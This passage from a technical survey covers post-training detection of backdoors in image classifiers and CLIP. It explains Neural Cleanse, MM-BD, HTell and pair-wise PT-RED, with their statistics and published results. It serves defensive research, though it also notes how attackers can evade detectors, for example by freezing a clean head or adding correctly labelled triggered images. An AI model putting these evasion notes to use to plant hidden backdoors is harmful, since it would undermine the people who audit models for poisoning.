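|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 97.2 | 2.1 (agaric) |
| Blended | 61.1 | 4.8 (doormat) |
| BadNet | 39.9 | 23.3 (echidna) |
| SIG | 37.4 | 17.6 (agaric) |
| WaNet | 26.4 | 26.0 (agaric) |
| BadEncoder | 4.2 | 0.6 (pillow) |

The method identified the right class in all six models, but the size of the rise varied more than twentyfold. It was largest for BadCLIP, an attack designed for this type of model, and smallest for BadEncoder, which alters the part of the model that processes images. The absolute rise was not a reliable guide to confidence. BadEncoder's small rise was seven times that of the next class, whereas for WaNet the correct class, "mushroom", led "agaric", a kind of mushroom, by only 192 images out of 50,000.

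Subtracting the clean predictions corrects for classes that are common in the test set, but not for classes that attract perturbed images even in a clean model. "Echidna", "ocarina" and "switch" were among the twenty largest rises in four of the six models, although no attacker had targeted them. This suggests that they attract perturbed images in CLIP even without poisoning. The published rises come only from poisoned models, so they do not show how much "mushroom" would have risen without a backdoor.

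*InverTune* also suggests that adversarial examples are imperfect substitutes for triggered images. With BadCLIP, the two kinds of image formed separate groups in the model's activations, though both tended towards the target class. When Sun, Li and colleagues tried to repair the models using the universal perturbations alone, the attack still succeeded 53% of the time on average. A perturbation can therefore reveal the target class without being similar enough to the trigger to remove the backdoor.

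### Starting from triggered images

If the defender has triggered images, the same search can provide evidence about the source class. For example, suppose a trigger makes the model classify an image of an automobile as "truck". The defender perturbs the image until the model stops predicting "truck", again without targeting a particular class. The model then often predicts "automobile".

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. For each attack, the model assigned at least 40% of the perturbed triggered images to their true class. Triggered images also needed more perturbation steps than clean images before the model's prediction changed. Yin and colleagues suggest that a successful perturbation stops activating the backdoor neurons, so the rest of the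 image determines the class.

The vision transformers showed a similar but weaker effect. Karayalçin and colleagues found that, at the same poisoning rate, 47% to 71% of perturbed triggered images returned to their true class for five of the six CIFAR-10 attacks. On CIFAR-100, 21% to 32% did so for six of the seven attacks. For the seventh, TrojanNN, one table gives 47.6%, but the counts in another amount to 4.9%. In the later layers, the perturbations shifted the activations against the backdoor direction, even for many images that did not return to their true class. This supports the explanation that the search first has to undo the trigger's effect.

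The test depends on having triggered images, which a defender with only the trained model lacks. Yin and colleagues looked for them in the training data. Their defence, AIBD, perturbs every training image and treats those that need the most steps as suspected poison. It then replaces their labels with the classes they land in and retrains the model. AIBD does this to correct labels, but counting the classes that the suspected images land in could also help to identify the source classes. If most of the suspected images labelled "truck" land in "automobile", the likely pair is (automobile, truck). The result for a single image is weak evidence, because some clean images also need many steps and many poisoned images land in classes other than their source.

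### Measuring how hard each class is to reach

Another approach is to push images towards each class in turn and measure how difficult this is. *Cassandra*, a method from Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), does this in its second stage. The first stage uses universal perturbations to decide whether the model is poisoned, and does not name a class. It combines the visual patterns in the perturbations with a measure called attack difficulty:

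γ = ‖Δx‖ / η,

where ‖Δx‖ is the perturbation's size and η is the share of images it causes the model to misclassify. A small perturbation that fools many images has a low attack difficulty.

If the first stage classifies the model as poisoned, the second computes perturbations aimed at each class and an attack difficulty for each class. It then measures how far each difficulty lies from the median, in units of the typical spread, and flags any class more than 2 units away. Because this test measures how easily a targeted search can reach each class, it can examine a target class that few images would reach without targeting, but the number of searches grows with the number of classes.

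Zhang and colleagues reported how often the method gave the right target class for small networks trained on handwritten digits and for two TrojAI collections of traffic-sign models. Each poisoned model had one target class.

| Models | Class test alone | Combined with the poisoning detector |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76.1% | 90.0% |
| TrojAI, trial round | 72.5% | 94.7% |
| TrojAI, first round | 70.0% | 88.1% |

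The improvement probably comes partly from clean models, for which the detector can prevent the class test from returning a target. The combined figures therefore may not be the accuracy on poisoned models alone. The TrojAI models in these rounds also had only five classes, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time, compared with 1% on a dataset with 100 classes.

A2D, another detector that uses adversarial perturbations, gives the whole model a single score for its sensitivity to them. A high score can be a sign that the model is poisoned, but it doesn't identify the source or target class.

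### Alternative triggers

Adversarial examples can also supply patterns that work in place of the original trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, found such patterns by inspecting adversarial examples. They first placed a noise-removing network in front of the classifier and combined its predictions over many noisy copies of each image, because adversarial perturbations made for an ordinary network usually look like noise. Adversarial examples for this smoothed classifier have features that a person can recognise.

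In one demonstration, a classifier of pandas and aeroplanes was poisoned so that a trigger patch of 30 by 30 pixels would make it label pandas as aeroplanes. The adversarial examples made from panda images contained patches of strong colour, often similar to the trigger's colours. A person could copy one of these colours, or cut out the patch, and use it as a new trigger on other images. The same procedure did not work against clean classifiers.

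They write that untargeted examples make the poisoned class obvious. The panda demonstration cannot test this, because a classifier with two classes has only one wrong answer. However, they also applied the method to ImageNet and TrojAI models with more classes. In practice, the method is limited by its reliance on a person's judgement about which regions look suspicious, and it does not apply directly to triggers such as warping, blending or photo filters.

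A defender who doesn't have the original trigger can use an alternative one to recompute the confusion matrix. The result is more reliable for the target class than for the source classes, because the alternative trigger might also work on classes that the original doesn't affect, which could make the list of source classes too long.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) explains that one backdoor can have many triggers because the network learns to assign a region of its activations to the target class, and many different changes to an image can produce activations in that region. Abad, Franch and colleagues searched for such changes by raising the target class's score while pushing the activations in the backdoor direction. After several defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance, alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A defender who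 has removed one trigger therefore needs to test the target class again with others.

However, finding a new perturbation that sends images to the suspected class does not prove that the attacker targeted that class, because a search aimed at any class can often succeed in a clean model too. Abad and colleagues could check that their perturbations used the backdoor because they had the original trigger and could calculate its direction. A defender without that trigger has to compare the suspected class with the others, for example by measuring the smallest pattern that sends images to each one.

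## One score for each possible target class

A defender can compare a suspected class fairly with the others by running the same search for every class and recording one detection statistic for each, which gives K statistics for a model with K classes. If the attack has a single target, that class's statistic should differ clearly from the others. The methods below measure different things, such as the size of a pattern in the image, the size of a shift in the activations, and how strongly the model can favour a class.

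### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known of these methods. It is a form of trigger inversion, so it relies on the pattern that changes the classifier's prediction to the target class being smaller than the patterns for the other classes.

The method describes each candidate trigger with a pattern and a mask. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 that sets how far the new colour replaces the old one. Together they turn an image x into

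A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 covers it completely. For a candidate target class t, the defender takes clean images x from all the other classes and solves

min over m and Δ: Σ_x ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|.

The loss ℓ is small when the model f labels the altered image as t. The second term penalises the mask's size |m|, which is the sum of its values (16 for a solid 4-by-4-pixel square). The weight λ balances the two terms, and the search adjusts it so that the model labels more than 99% of the images as t with the final pattern.

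With CIFAR-10, the defender runs this search ten times. If a small patch makes the model classify images of every other class as "truck", the search for "truck" should end with a mask about as small as the patch, and the other nine with larger ones.

### Deciding which mask is unusually small

Suppose the ten masks have sizes of 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 98, 102, 97 and 30. Neural Cleanse compares them using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. The anomaly index of class k, whose mask has size s_k, is

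index_k = |s_k − median| / (1.4826 · MAD).

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. In this example, the median is 99. The distances from it are 9, 4, 1, 1, 6, 11, 1, 3, 2 and 69, and their median is 3.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives a denominator of about 5.2, so the index of the last class is 69/5.2, or about 13.

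Wang, Yao and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. A backdoor should make a mask smaller, so the method ignores the class with a mask of 110, which is above the median, even though its index is 2.1.

An ordinary z-score (the distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation) separates the last class much less clearly. The mean is 92.7 and the standard deviation is 21.5, so the z-score is only about −2.9. The small mask itself lowers the mean and accounts for most of the standard deviation. If the mask shrank from 30 to 1, its z-score would barely change, from −2.91 to −2.96, while its anomaly index would rise from 13 to 19.

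The z-score can't go much further because it has a fixed limit. If one value lies a distance d from the mean, the other K − 1 values must together balance it, so their squared distances add up to at least d²/(K − 1). The variance is then at least

(1/K) · (d² + d²/(K − 1)) = d²/(K − 1),

and no z-score can be larger in size than √(K − 1). The limit is 3 for ten classes, about 6.5 for 43 and about 14.1 for 200. A defender who requires a z-score below −3.5 will therefore never flag a class in a ten-class model, however small its mask.

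A different weakness of the median-based index is its false alarm rate. If the mask sizes of unattacked classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of these classes would have masks small enough to give an index above 2. A clean ten-class model would then have roughly a one in five chance of a false alarm. Xiang and colleagues also point out that with K classes and one score per target, a defender has only K − 1 values that are certain to come from unattacked classes. For a ten-class model that is nine values, which give only a rough idea of what is normal.

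### How Neural Cleanse performed

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All the attacks were all-to-one. Four of the attacks used a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger and poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data. The other two models were face recognition models from an earlier attack, with triggers covering 7% of the image.

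The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The method flagged the true target every time, and in four models it flagged nothing else. In a model with 1,283 faces, it also flagged 23 unattacked classes. A normal distribution would produce about 29 such classes by chance, so a fixed threshold of 2 is poorly suited to a model with this many classes. Some of the 23 may also have strong natural features that make them easy to reach.

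The recovered pattern did not have to match the real trigger. On the digits, the mask and the trigger were in the same corner, but the mask had a size of 12 and the trigger had a size of 16. For one of the 7% triggers, the mask was less than a tenth of the trigger's size and appeared in a different part of the image, yet it still led to the right class.

Large triggers weaken the signal: in the traffic-sign model, which had 43 classes, the index fell below 2 once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32-pixel image. Having several targets in one model also weakens it, because small masks are no longer unusual. When each target had its own trigger, the outlier test became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets, or more than three of the ten in the digit model. An all-to-all attack makes every class a target, which leaves no unattacked class for comparison.

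The mask search also assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern of pixels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) notes that such searches fail on triggers such as a change in the image's style. A style change may alter every pixel, and differently in each image, so no small mask can reproduce it. This is one reason later methods replaced the mask with measurements of the model's scores or activations.

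### The largest margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, dropped the clean images as well as the mask. As noted earlier, their method scores each class c by the largest margin that an artificial input can produce:

r_c = max over x: [z_c(x) − max_{k≠c} z_k(x)].

Here z_k is the model's score for class k before the softmax. The search starts from 30 images of random noise, repeatedly changes their pixels in the direction that increases the margin, and keeps the largest margin found. The final image does not have to look like anything recognizable.

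They expect the target class to have the largest margin because the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, while ordinary trucks vary in shape, colour and viewpoint. The model therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's score and lowers the scores of the other classes.

A linear model, like the one used earlier to explain backdoors, gives some support for this. Suppose it has a weight vector w_k for each class k and gets every training image right by a margin of at least τ. A clean automobile x must then satisfy

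w_auto · x − w_truck · x ≥ τ,

and the same automobile with trigger v, labelled "truck", must satisfy

w_truck · (x + v) − w_auto · (x + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two inequalities gives

w_truck · v − w_auto · v ≥ 2τ.

With the trigger alone, the margin of "truck" over "automobile" is therefore at least twice that required of an ordinary image. This does not prove that "truck" has the largest margin, because the result compares "truck" only with the source class and compares minimum values.

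To test the largest margin, r_max, the method fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the other K − 1 margins. If H is the fitted share of values below a given margin, then

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1).

The method reports an attack if p is below 0.05 and names the class with the largest margin as the target. To reach that threshold, r_max has to exceed about 99.4% of the fitted distribution with ten classes, and about 99.97% with 200. This adjustment for the number of classes is an advantage over a fixed index of 2.

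Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared the method with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, training 30 models for each attack. The table gives the percentage of models in which each method detected the attack and identified the correct target class.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, one source | Neural Cleanse, nine sources | MM-BD, one source | MM-BD, nine sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 67 | 100 | 87 | 90 |
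| Single pixel | 57 | 37 | 83 | 100 |
| BadNet patch | 93 | 97 | 90 | 100 |
| Single-colour patch | 90 | 77 | 77 | 100 |
| Blended noise patch | 37 | 33 | 87 | 100 |

MM-BD depended much less on the kind of trigger. It also raised fewer false alarms, flagging four of 30 clean models compared with 13 for Neural Cleanse, which was given only ten clean images per class. Four in 30 is more than the 5% that the threshold is meant to allow. The method always leaves out the largest margin when it fits the curve, even for a clean model, and this may make the curve too narrow.

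MM-BD detected weak backdoors less often. In a clean-label attack, it detected the backdoor in one of ten models when the attack success rate was 11%, in six at 65%, and in all ten at 94%.

The high figures from 2022 do not hold for backdoored models in general. On a 2026 collection of 1,350 backdoored models, with more varied attacks and network designs, MM-BD found the right target in 35% and wrongly flagged 19% of the clean models. Neural Cleanse found the right target in 53% to 100% of models, depending on the dataset, though the 100% came from only 20 models trained on digits.

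### The smallest shift in internal features

A defender with clean images can also run the Neural Cleanse search on activations instead of pixels. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses the activations just before the final layer. A trigger changes these activations in a similar way for many images. The size of the smallest change that makes the classifier predict a class can serve as that class's score.

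Let h_i be the activations for clean image i and w_k the final layer's weights for class k. The method looks for the smallest single shift s_k that moves every image to class k:

minimise ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (h_i + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

Each condition requires class k to score at least as high as class j on image i after the shift. The formula leaves out the constant that the final layer adds to each score. For each rival class j, only the image hardest to move matters, because any shift that works for that image also works for the rest. With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine.

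The problem is a convex quadratic programme, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A search over pixels has no such guarantee, because the image passes through many non-linear layers before the final one.

Iwahana and colleagues convert the K shift sizes to z-scores and flag any class whose score is below a threshold. They tested six all-to-one attacks on each of three datasets, at a 10% poisoning rate.

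| Dataset | Classes | Largest possible size of z | Target class, six attacks | Lowest class in the clean model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.0 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −1.48 | −2.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 6.5 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −1.52 | −2.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 14.1 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −2.45 | −3.5 |

The target class had the lowest score in all 18 backdoored models. On CIFAR-10, some scores came close to the limit of 3, and the second-lowest score was never below −0.55. The triggers included slight warping and patterns that vary with the image, neither of which fits a fixed mask well.

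The thresholds are less convincing because they depend on the dataset. A threshold of −2.0 would have flagged the clean Tiny-ImageNet model, and one of −3.5 could never flag a CIFAR-10 model. The median-based index would remove the upper limit, but a defender would still need to allow for the number of classes. The published table also has only one clean model per dataset, too few to estimate the method's false alarm rate.

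The same experiments suggest how much knowing the target class helps a defender. Iwahana and colleagues repaired each model by training it to classify images correctly even after the target's shift. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate to 2.4% and left accuracy at 92.2%. When they instead used the shift of a randomly chosen class at each training step, the attack success rate was 4.7% and accuracy was 90.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, knowing the target made a larger difference to accuracy, which was 58.9% with the target's shift and 53.8% with random ones.

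### Random inputs to the final layers

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HTell, the fastest of these methods. It divides a model into a backbone, which turns the image into activations, and a head, which turns the activations into class scores. HTell skips the backbone and feeds random numbers straight into the head, without any search.

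The idea is that a backdoor enlarges the region of activations that the head assigns to the target class, so random points land there more often or with greater confidence. For N random inputs, where p_{n,k} is the probability that the head gives class k on input n, the usual score is the average

r_k = (1/N) Σ_n p_{n,k}.

For one network design, the square root of Σ_n p²_{n,k} worked better, because it gives more weight to a few very confident answers. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, HTell reports an attack and identifies the class with that score as the target. In one experiment with ten classes, the threshold was 0.179, whereas each class would have scored 0.1 if the head had favoured them all equally.

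Yu and colleagues tested 4,850 backdoored models and 426 clean ones. HTell detected the attack and identified the target class in 99.03% of the backdoored models, and flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. It took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model. MM-BD took almost seven minutes on average on the smaller collection mentioned above. HTell also detected 87 of 88 models with patch attacks designed to evade detection, while MM-BD detected five of them.

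HTell is fast and needs no images, but these results depend on settings and thresholds that Yu and colleagues chose for each network design using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. The random inputs also have to resemble the activations that the head normally receives. For ResNet18, a common network, numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 gave a detection rate of 99.1%, while numbers from a normal distribution gave 81.3%. For a variant of the same network, the normal distribution worked far better. A defender with an unfamiliar network and no similar models would have trouble choosing between the two distributions.

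In a separate test, Yu and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate from 10% to 1%, and HTell found 43 of 48 models instead of all 48. An attacker who knows about the method can reduce detection more by training a clean model, freezing its head and then training only the backbone on poisoned data, which leaves no trace of the backdoor in the head. Detection then fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs. It recovered to about 90% when Yu and colleagues fed the random numbers into an earlier layer.

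HTell does not identify a target class for every kind of attack. An all-to-all attack enlarges many regions, and a clean-label attack may not produce a clear peak even though it has a single target. For these attacks, Yu and colleagues compared the whole set of class scores with the average for clean models. This variant detected 693 of 700 all-to-all models and 86 of 88 clean-label models as poisoned, but it cannot identify which classes were targeted.

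### What averaging over source classes hides

Neural Cleanse and the activation-shift method both look for one change that works on images from all the other classes. That suits an all-to-one attack, but in a one-to-one attack the trigger has to work on only one of those classes.

Suppose a trigger makes the model classify 98% of automobiles as "truck" and has no effect on the other eight classes. With equal numbers of images from each class, its average success over the nine classes is

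(98% + 8 × 0%) / 9 ≈ 11%.

A search that requires 99% success can't stop at this trigger. It has to enlarge the pattern until images from the other eight classes are also classified as trucks, and the backdoor doesn't help with those. The final mask may then be about as large as the mask for an unattacked class. Lowering the requirement doesn't help much. Even at 80%, a trigger that works on 98% of the images in each source class it affects would have to affect eight of the nine source classes. With 100 classes, a trigger that affects only one source class would have an average success rate of only about 1%.

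The activation-shift method is even stricter because its shift has to move every image. A single class that the backdoor does not affect could make the target's shift as large as any other. Iwahana and colleagues tested only all-to-one attacks, so their results don't show how much this matters in practice.

Real triggers are rarely that selective. Xiang and colleagues tested 50 models with automobile-to-truck backdoors by adding each trigger to test images from the other eight classes. Many of the models also classified a large share of the images from some of those classes as "truck". The researchers attribute this to similarities between those classes and automobiles. If a trigger worked on 98% of automobiles, 60% of four other classes and 20% of the remaining four, its average across the nine classes would be 46% instead of 11%. The search would have much less left to do, and the mask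 for "truck" could still be unusually small.

This may explain why Neural Cleanse did well against some one-to-one attacks in the comparison with MM-BD. It identified the target class in 93% of the models with a BadNet patch and one source class, almost the same as with nine source classes. Averaged over the five triggers, its success rate was 69% with either one or nine source classes, so the type of trigger mattered more than the number of sources. But Xiang and colleagues found that it missed most one-to-one attacks with fainter triggers. An attacker can also reduce the spillover by using correctly labelled images that contain the trigger.

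MM-BD and HTell use no images from the source classes, so they have no average to dilute. MM-BD was still less successful with one source class (85% on average) than with nine (98% on average). Yu and colleagues did not report results for one-to-one attacks.

None of these scores identifies the source classes, and neither does the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovers, because the search makes that pattern work on every class, including those the real trigger doesn't affect. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggested running a separate search for each ordered pair of source and target classes, using only images from the source class. This found a one-to-one backdoor they had planted in a digit classifier. For Tiny-ImageNet, it would take 39,800 searches instead of 200.

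## One score for each pair of source and target classes

Running a separate search for every ordered pair of classes avoids averaging over source classes. Xiang and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2019, which Yang and colleagues call PT-RED. For K classes, it produces K(K − 1) statistics instead of K, and it identifies a source class as well as a target class.

### The search for one pair

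PT-RED assumes that the attacker adds a faint pattern to the image, such as the four-pixel pattern or the chessboard in the automobile example. For a pair (s, t), the defender takes a set D_s of clean images from class s and looks for the smallest common perturbation v that makes the model label at least a share π of them as t:

minimise d(v) subject to (1/|D_s|) Σ_{x in D_s} 1{f([x + v]_c) = t} ≥ π.

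Here d(v) is the size of the perturbation, usually its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The brackets [·]_c replace any pixel value outside the valid range with the nearest valid one. Xiang and colleagues mostly set π to 0.8, so with 100 automobile images, the perturbation for (automobile, truck) must make the model classify at least 80 as trucks.

Gradient descent can't solve this problem directly. The constraint counts images, and a tiny change to v usually leaves the count as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PT-RED instead minimises a smooth substitute, the negative average probability of class t:

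J_st(v) = −(1/|D_s|) Σ_{x in D_s} p(t | [x + v]_c).

The search starts from v = 0 and repeats the step

v ← v − δ · ∇J_st(v),

where δ is the step size. After each step, it recomputes the share of images that the model labels t, and it stops when that share reaches π.

This loop tries to keep d(v) small by growing the perturbation gradually from zero and stopping as soon as it works, without minimising d(v) explicitly. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) explains that large steps may produce a perturbation much bigger than the smallest one that would work. Very small steps make the search slow.

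An approximate answer is good enough if attacked pairs need much smaller perturbations than the others. Xiang and colleagues tried two other substitutes for the constraint, one that ignored images already labelled t and one that ignored images the model had misclassified from the start. Neither changed the results much. The choice of π made a moderate difference, but across 25 models with the four-pixel backdoor, detection accuracy was at least 80% for every value they tried between 0.4 and 0.9.

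### Testing the smallest perturbation

The searches give one perturbation v_st for each pair, and PT-RED uses the reciprocal of its size as the detection statistic:

r_st = 1 / d(v_st).

Taking the reciprocal turns an unusually small perturbation into an unusually large value. In one group of models with an automobile-to-truck backdoor, the average perturbation size was about 0.10 for the attacked pair and 1.24 for the other pairs, which gives reciprocals of about 10 and 0.8. The attacker's chessboard trigger had a size of 1.2 in these models, six times its usual strength, but the search needed only a much fainter version of it, so making the trigger stronger did not hide the backdoor.

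To judge whether the largest reciprocal is an outlier, the defender needs a null distribution, which is the distribution that the statistic follows for pairs nobody has attacked. PT-RED uses a Gamma distribution and estimates it from the model's own pairs. Some of those pairs may belong to an attack, however. If the attack has a single target, at most K − 1 pairs lead to it, so PT-RED sets aside the K − 1 largest reciprocals. This leaves

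K(K − 1) − (K − 1) = (K − 1)²

values for the fit. With ten classes, there are 90 pairs, of which PT-RED sets aside nine and uses 81, compared with the nine values available with one score per target class.

Some or all of the nine largest values may still be ordinary, and in a clean model they all are. If the defender fitted a curve to the other 81 as though they were the whole sample, its upper tail would be too short, and ordinary large values would look suspicious. PT-RED therefore fits the conditional density

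g(r | r < r_min) = g(r) / G(r_min),

where r_min is the smallest of the nine values set aside, g is the Gamma density and G(r) is the share of the Gamma distribution below r. It chooses the Gamma distribution that makes the 81 values most likely under this formula, and then uses the whole distribution, including the part above r_min. MM-BD makes no such correction for the value it leaves out.

The p-value is the chance that the largest of K(K − 1) ordinary reciprocals would be at least as large as the observed maximum, r_max:

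p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1)).

For ten classes the exponent is 90. If r_max exceeds 99.9% of the fitted distribution, G is 0.999 and p is about 0.086, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If r_max exceeds 99.99%, p is about 0.009. To bring p below the threshold, r_max must exceed about 99.94% of the distribution. PT-RED then reports an attack and returns the pair with the largest reciprocal, along with that pair's perturbation as an estimate of the trigger.

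The formula treats the reciprocals as independent, although those for pairs that share a class probably aren't entirely independent. At a threshold of 0.2, about five false alarms would be expected among 25 clean models, but the different versions of the method raised between none and two. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the Gamma distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the reciprocals of the clean models.

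The largest values have to be left out when fitting the distribution, because the attacked pairs stretch the curve used to detect them. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the distribution to all 90 reciprocals, detection fell from 92% to 48% for the four-pixel backdoor, from 92% to 44% for a chessboard with one source class, and from 100% to 52% for a chessboard with nine.

The fit also needs enough classes. Three classes give six pairs, which leaves only four values for the fit after PT-RED sets two aside. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a backdoor detector for language models, uses a similar p-value with one score per class but switches to a fixed threshold when there are too few classes to estimate a null distribution.

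### Correcting for classes the model already confuses

A pair can have a small perturbation simply because the model often confuses the two classes. The unpoisoned federated model described earlier labelled 200 of 1,000 test dogs as cats. A search for (dog, cat) in such a model would start at 20% and need only 60 more percentage points to reach 80%, while a search for (airplane, bird) would start near zero.

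Xiang and colleagues correct for this by estimating how large a perturbation would have produced the initial confusion. Suppose the share of dogs labelled as cats rises in a straight line from 20% with no perturbation to 80% at a size of 0.9. Extended backwards, the line reaches zero at −0.3. The correction therefore adds 0.3 to the perturbation's size, which raises it from 0.9 to 1.2 and lowers its reciprocal from 1.11 to 0.83.

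The real relationship is usually a curve, so the method fits a polynomial to the sizes d_τ and shares ρ_τ that it recorded after each step τ of the search:

d_0 = argmin over d of min over a_1, …, a_M of Σ_τ [Σ_{m=1}^{M} a_m (d_τ + d)^m − ρ_τ]².

The polynomial has no constant term, so the share is zero when the size is zero. The shift d_0 is the distance to the right that the recorded points must move to best fit such a curve. The corrected statistic is 1/(d(v_st) + d_0). Xiang and colleagues used a polynomial of degree 3 and found that degrees 2, 4 and 5 gave similar results.

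For the four-pixel backdoor, the correction raised detection from 92% to 96% at a p-value threshold of 0.05, and from 84% to 96% at a threshold of 0.01. It has no effect on a pair whose initial confusion is zero. Two classes can look alike to a network that rarely confuses them, and the perturbation between them may then be as small as for an attacked pair.

### Comparison with Neural Cleanse

Xiang and colleagues compared their method with Neural Cleanse on four groups of 25 ResNet-20 models trained on CIFAR-10. Two groups had an automobile-to-truck backdoor, one with the four-pixel trigger and the other with the chessboard trigger. A third had a chessboard trigger with all nine other classes as sources, and the fourth was clean. Each defender had 100 clean images per class. The table gives the percentage of models that each version judged correctly.

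| Method | Four pixels, one source | Chessboard, one source | Chessboard, nine sources | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-RED, L2 norm | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| PT-RED, confusion correction | 96 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| PT-RED, L1 norm | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Neural Cleanse, usual settings | 36 | 16 | 100 | 84 |
| Neural Cleanse, L2 norm | 56 | 64 | 100 | 72 |
| Neural Cleanse, smaller size penalty | 40 | 28 | 100 | 76 |
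| Neural Cleanse, 50% success required | 36 | 16 | 88 | 96 |

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Except in the last row, both methods had to reach 80% success in each search.

With nine source classes, the two methods did about equally well. With one source class, PT-RED did far better, even under a stricter standard: a detection counted only if PT-RED identified a pair that the attacker had chosen, whereas Neural Cleanse had to identify only the target class. Adjusting the threshold for Neural Cleanse would not have made it as good as PT-RED, because the anomaly indices of the clean models overlapped with those of the models with a one-source chessboard backdoor. PT-RED's p-values separated the groups well enough that thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 gave similar results.

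The comparison favoured PT-RED because both triggers were faint patterns added to the image, the kind PT-RED searches for, while Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that replaces part of the image. The results therefore do not show how much of the gap comes from averaging over source classes. The attacks also poisoned about 2% of the training data, and Yang and colleagues later found much lower detection rates for some triggers when the attacker used as little poison as possible.

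### Collateral damage

Most of PT-RED's mistakes were in identifying the source class, because of collateral damage. With the one-source chessboard, every version identified the right target in all 25 models, so the two failures came from identifying the wrong source.

In *L-RED*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) define a class as suffering collateral damage if the model assigns significantly more of that class's images to the target class when they carry the trigger than when they are clean. The class's damage rate is the share of its triggered images that the model assigns to the target.

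If a trigger works almost as well on ships as on automobiles, the smallest perturbation for (ship, truck) will be about as small as the one for (automobile, truck), so either pair may have the largest reciprocal. Every wrong source class that PT-RED identified had a damage rate above 88.4%, so the backdoor did affect those classes, even though the attacker hadn't intended it to.

For the same reason, a defender can't easily tell an attack on one class with heavy collateral damage from an attack on several classes. PT-RED therefore reports only the pair with the largest reciprocal. Xiang and colleagues expected that the next-largest values could reveal further source classes if a backdoor worked only on the classes the attacker had chosen.

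Yang and colleagues measured how much the damage varies between triggers. They trained ten CIFAR-10 models for each one-to-one attack. The mixed-label versions also use correctly labelled triggered images, as described earlier. The damage rates below are averages over the eight uninvolved classes.

| Trigger | Success on the source class | Collateral damage | Collateral damage with mixed labels |
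|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 90.5% | 58.4% | 24.4% |
| BadNet patch | 92.2% | 54.3% | 24.6% |
| Blended patch | 90.5% | 41.8% | 6.5% |
| Single pixel | 93.0% | 36.4% | 4.3% |
| Input-aware | 87.0% | 26.0% | – |
| WaNet | 91.0% | 3.6% | – |
| BPP | 100.0% | 2.5% | – |

WaNet and BPP had almost no effect on the uninvolved classes, so harm to these classes is common but not inevitable. It also depends on the dataset. When Yang and colleagues used seven source classes on German traffic signs, the classifier assigned 98.8% of triggered images from the uninvolved classes to the target class with the BadNet patch, but only 10.9% with the blended patch.

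One explanation for this damage is the resemblance between classes that Xiang and colleagues pointed to in 2019. In *L-RED*, they also suggested that a network may learn the trigger separately from the source class's features, in which case the trigger could affect any class. The evidence partly supports both explanations. In ten models with an airplane-to-automobile backdoor, birds and ships were affected more than the other uninvolved classes, and both share backgrounds of sky or open water with many airplane photographs. But an average of more than 50% across eight classes seems too high for resemblance alone to explain.

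In the mixed-label attack, a few counterexamples made the backdoor more selective, which supports the idea that the network learns the trigger separately. For the BadNet patch, adding correctly labelled triggered images equal to 0.05% of the training set, or about 25 images, reduced the average damage rate from 54.3% to 29.3%. With 0.3%, it fell to 11.8%, while the attack still succeeded on 88.9% of source-class images.

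Xiang and colleagues designed UMD to detect attacks with several class pairs. It still performs relatively well against one-to-one attacks because the trigger also works on pairs the attacker didn't choose that have the same target class, in several cases with a success rate above 80%. These extra pairs help UMD identify the target class, but its list of pairs can't exactly match the attacker's choice because it always selects at least two.

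### Other kinds of triggers

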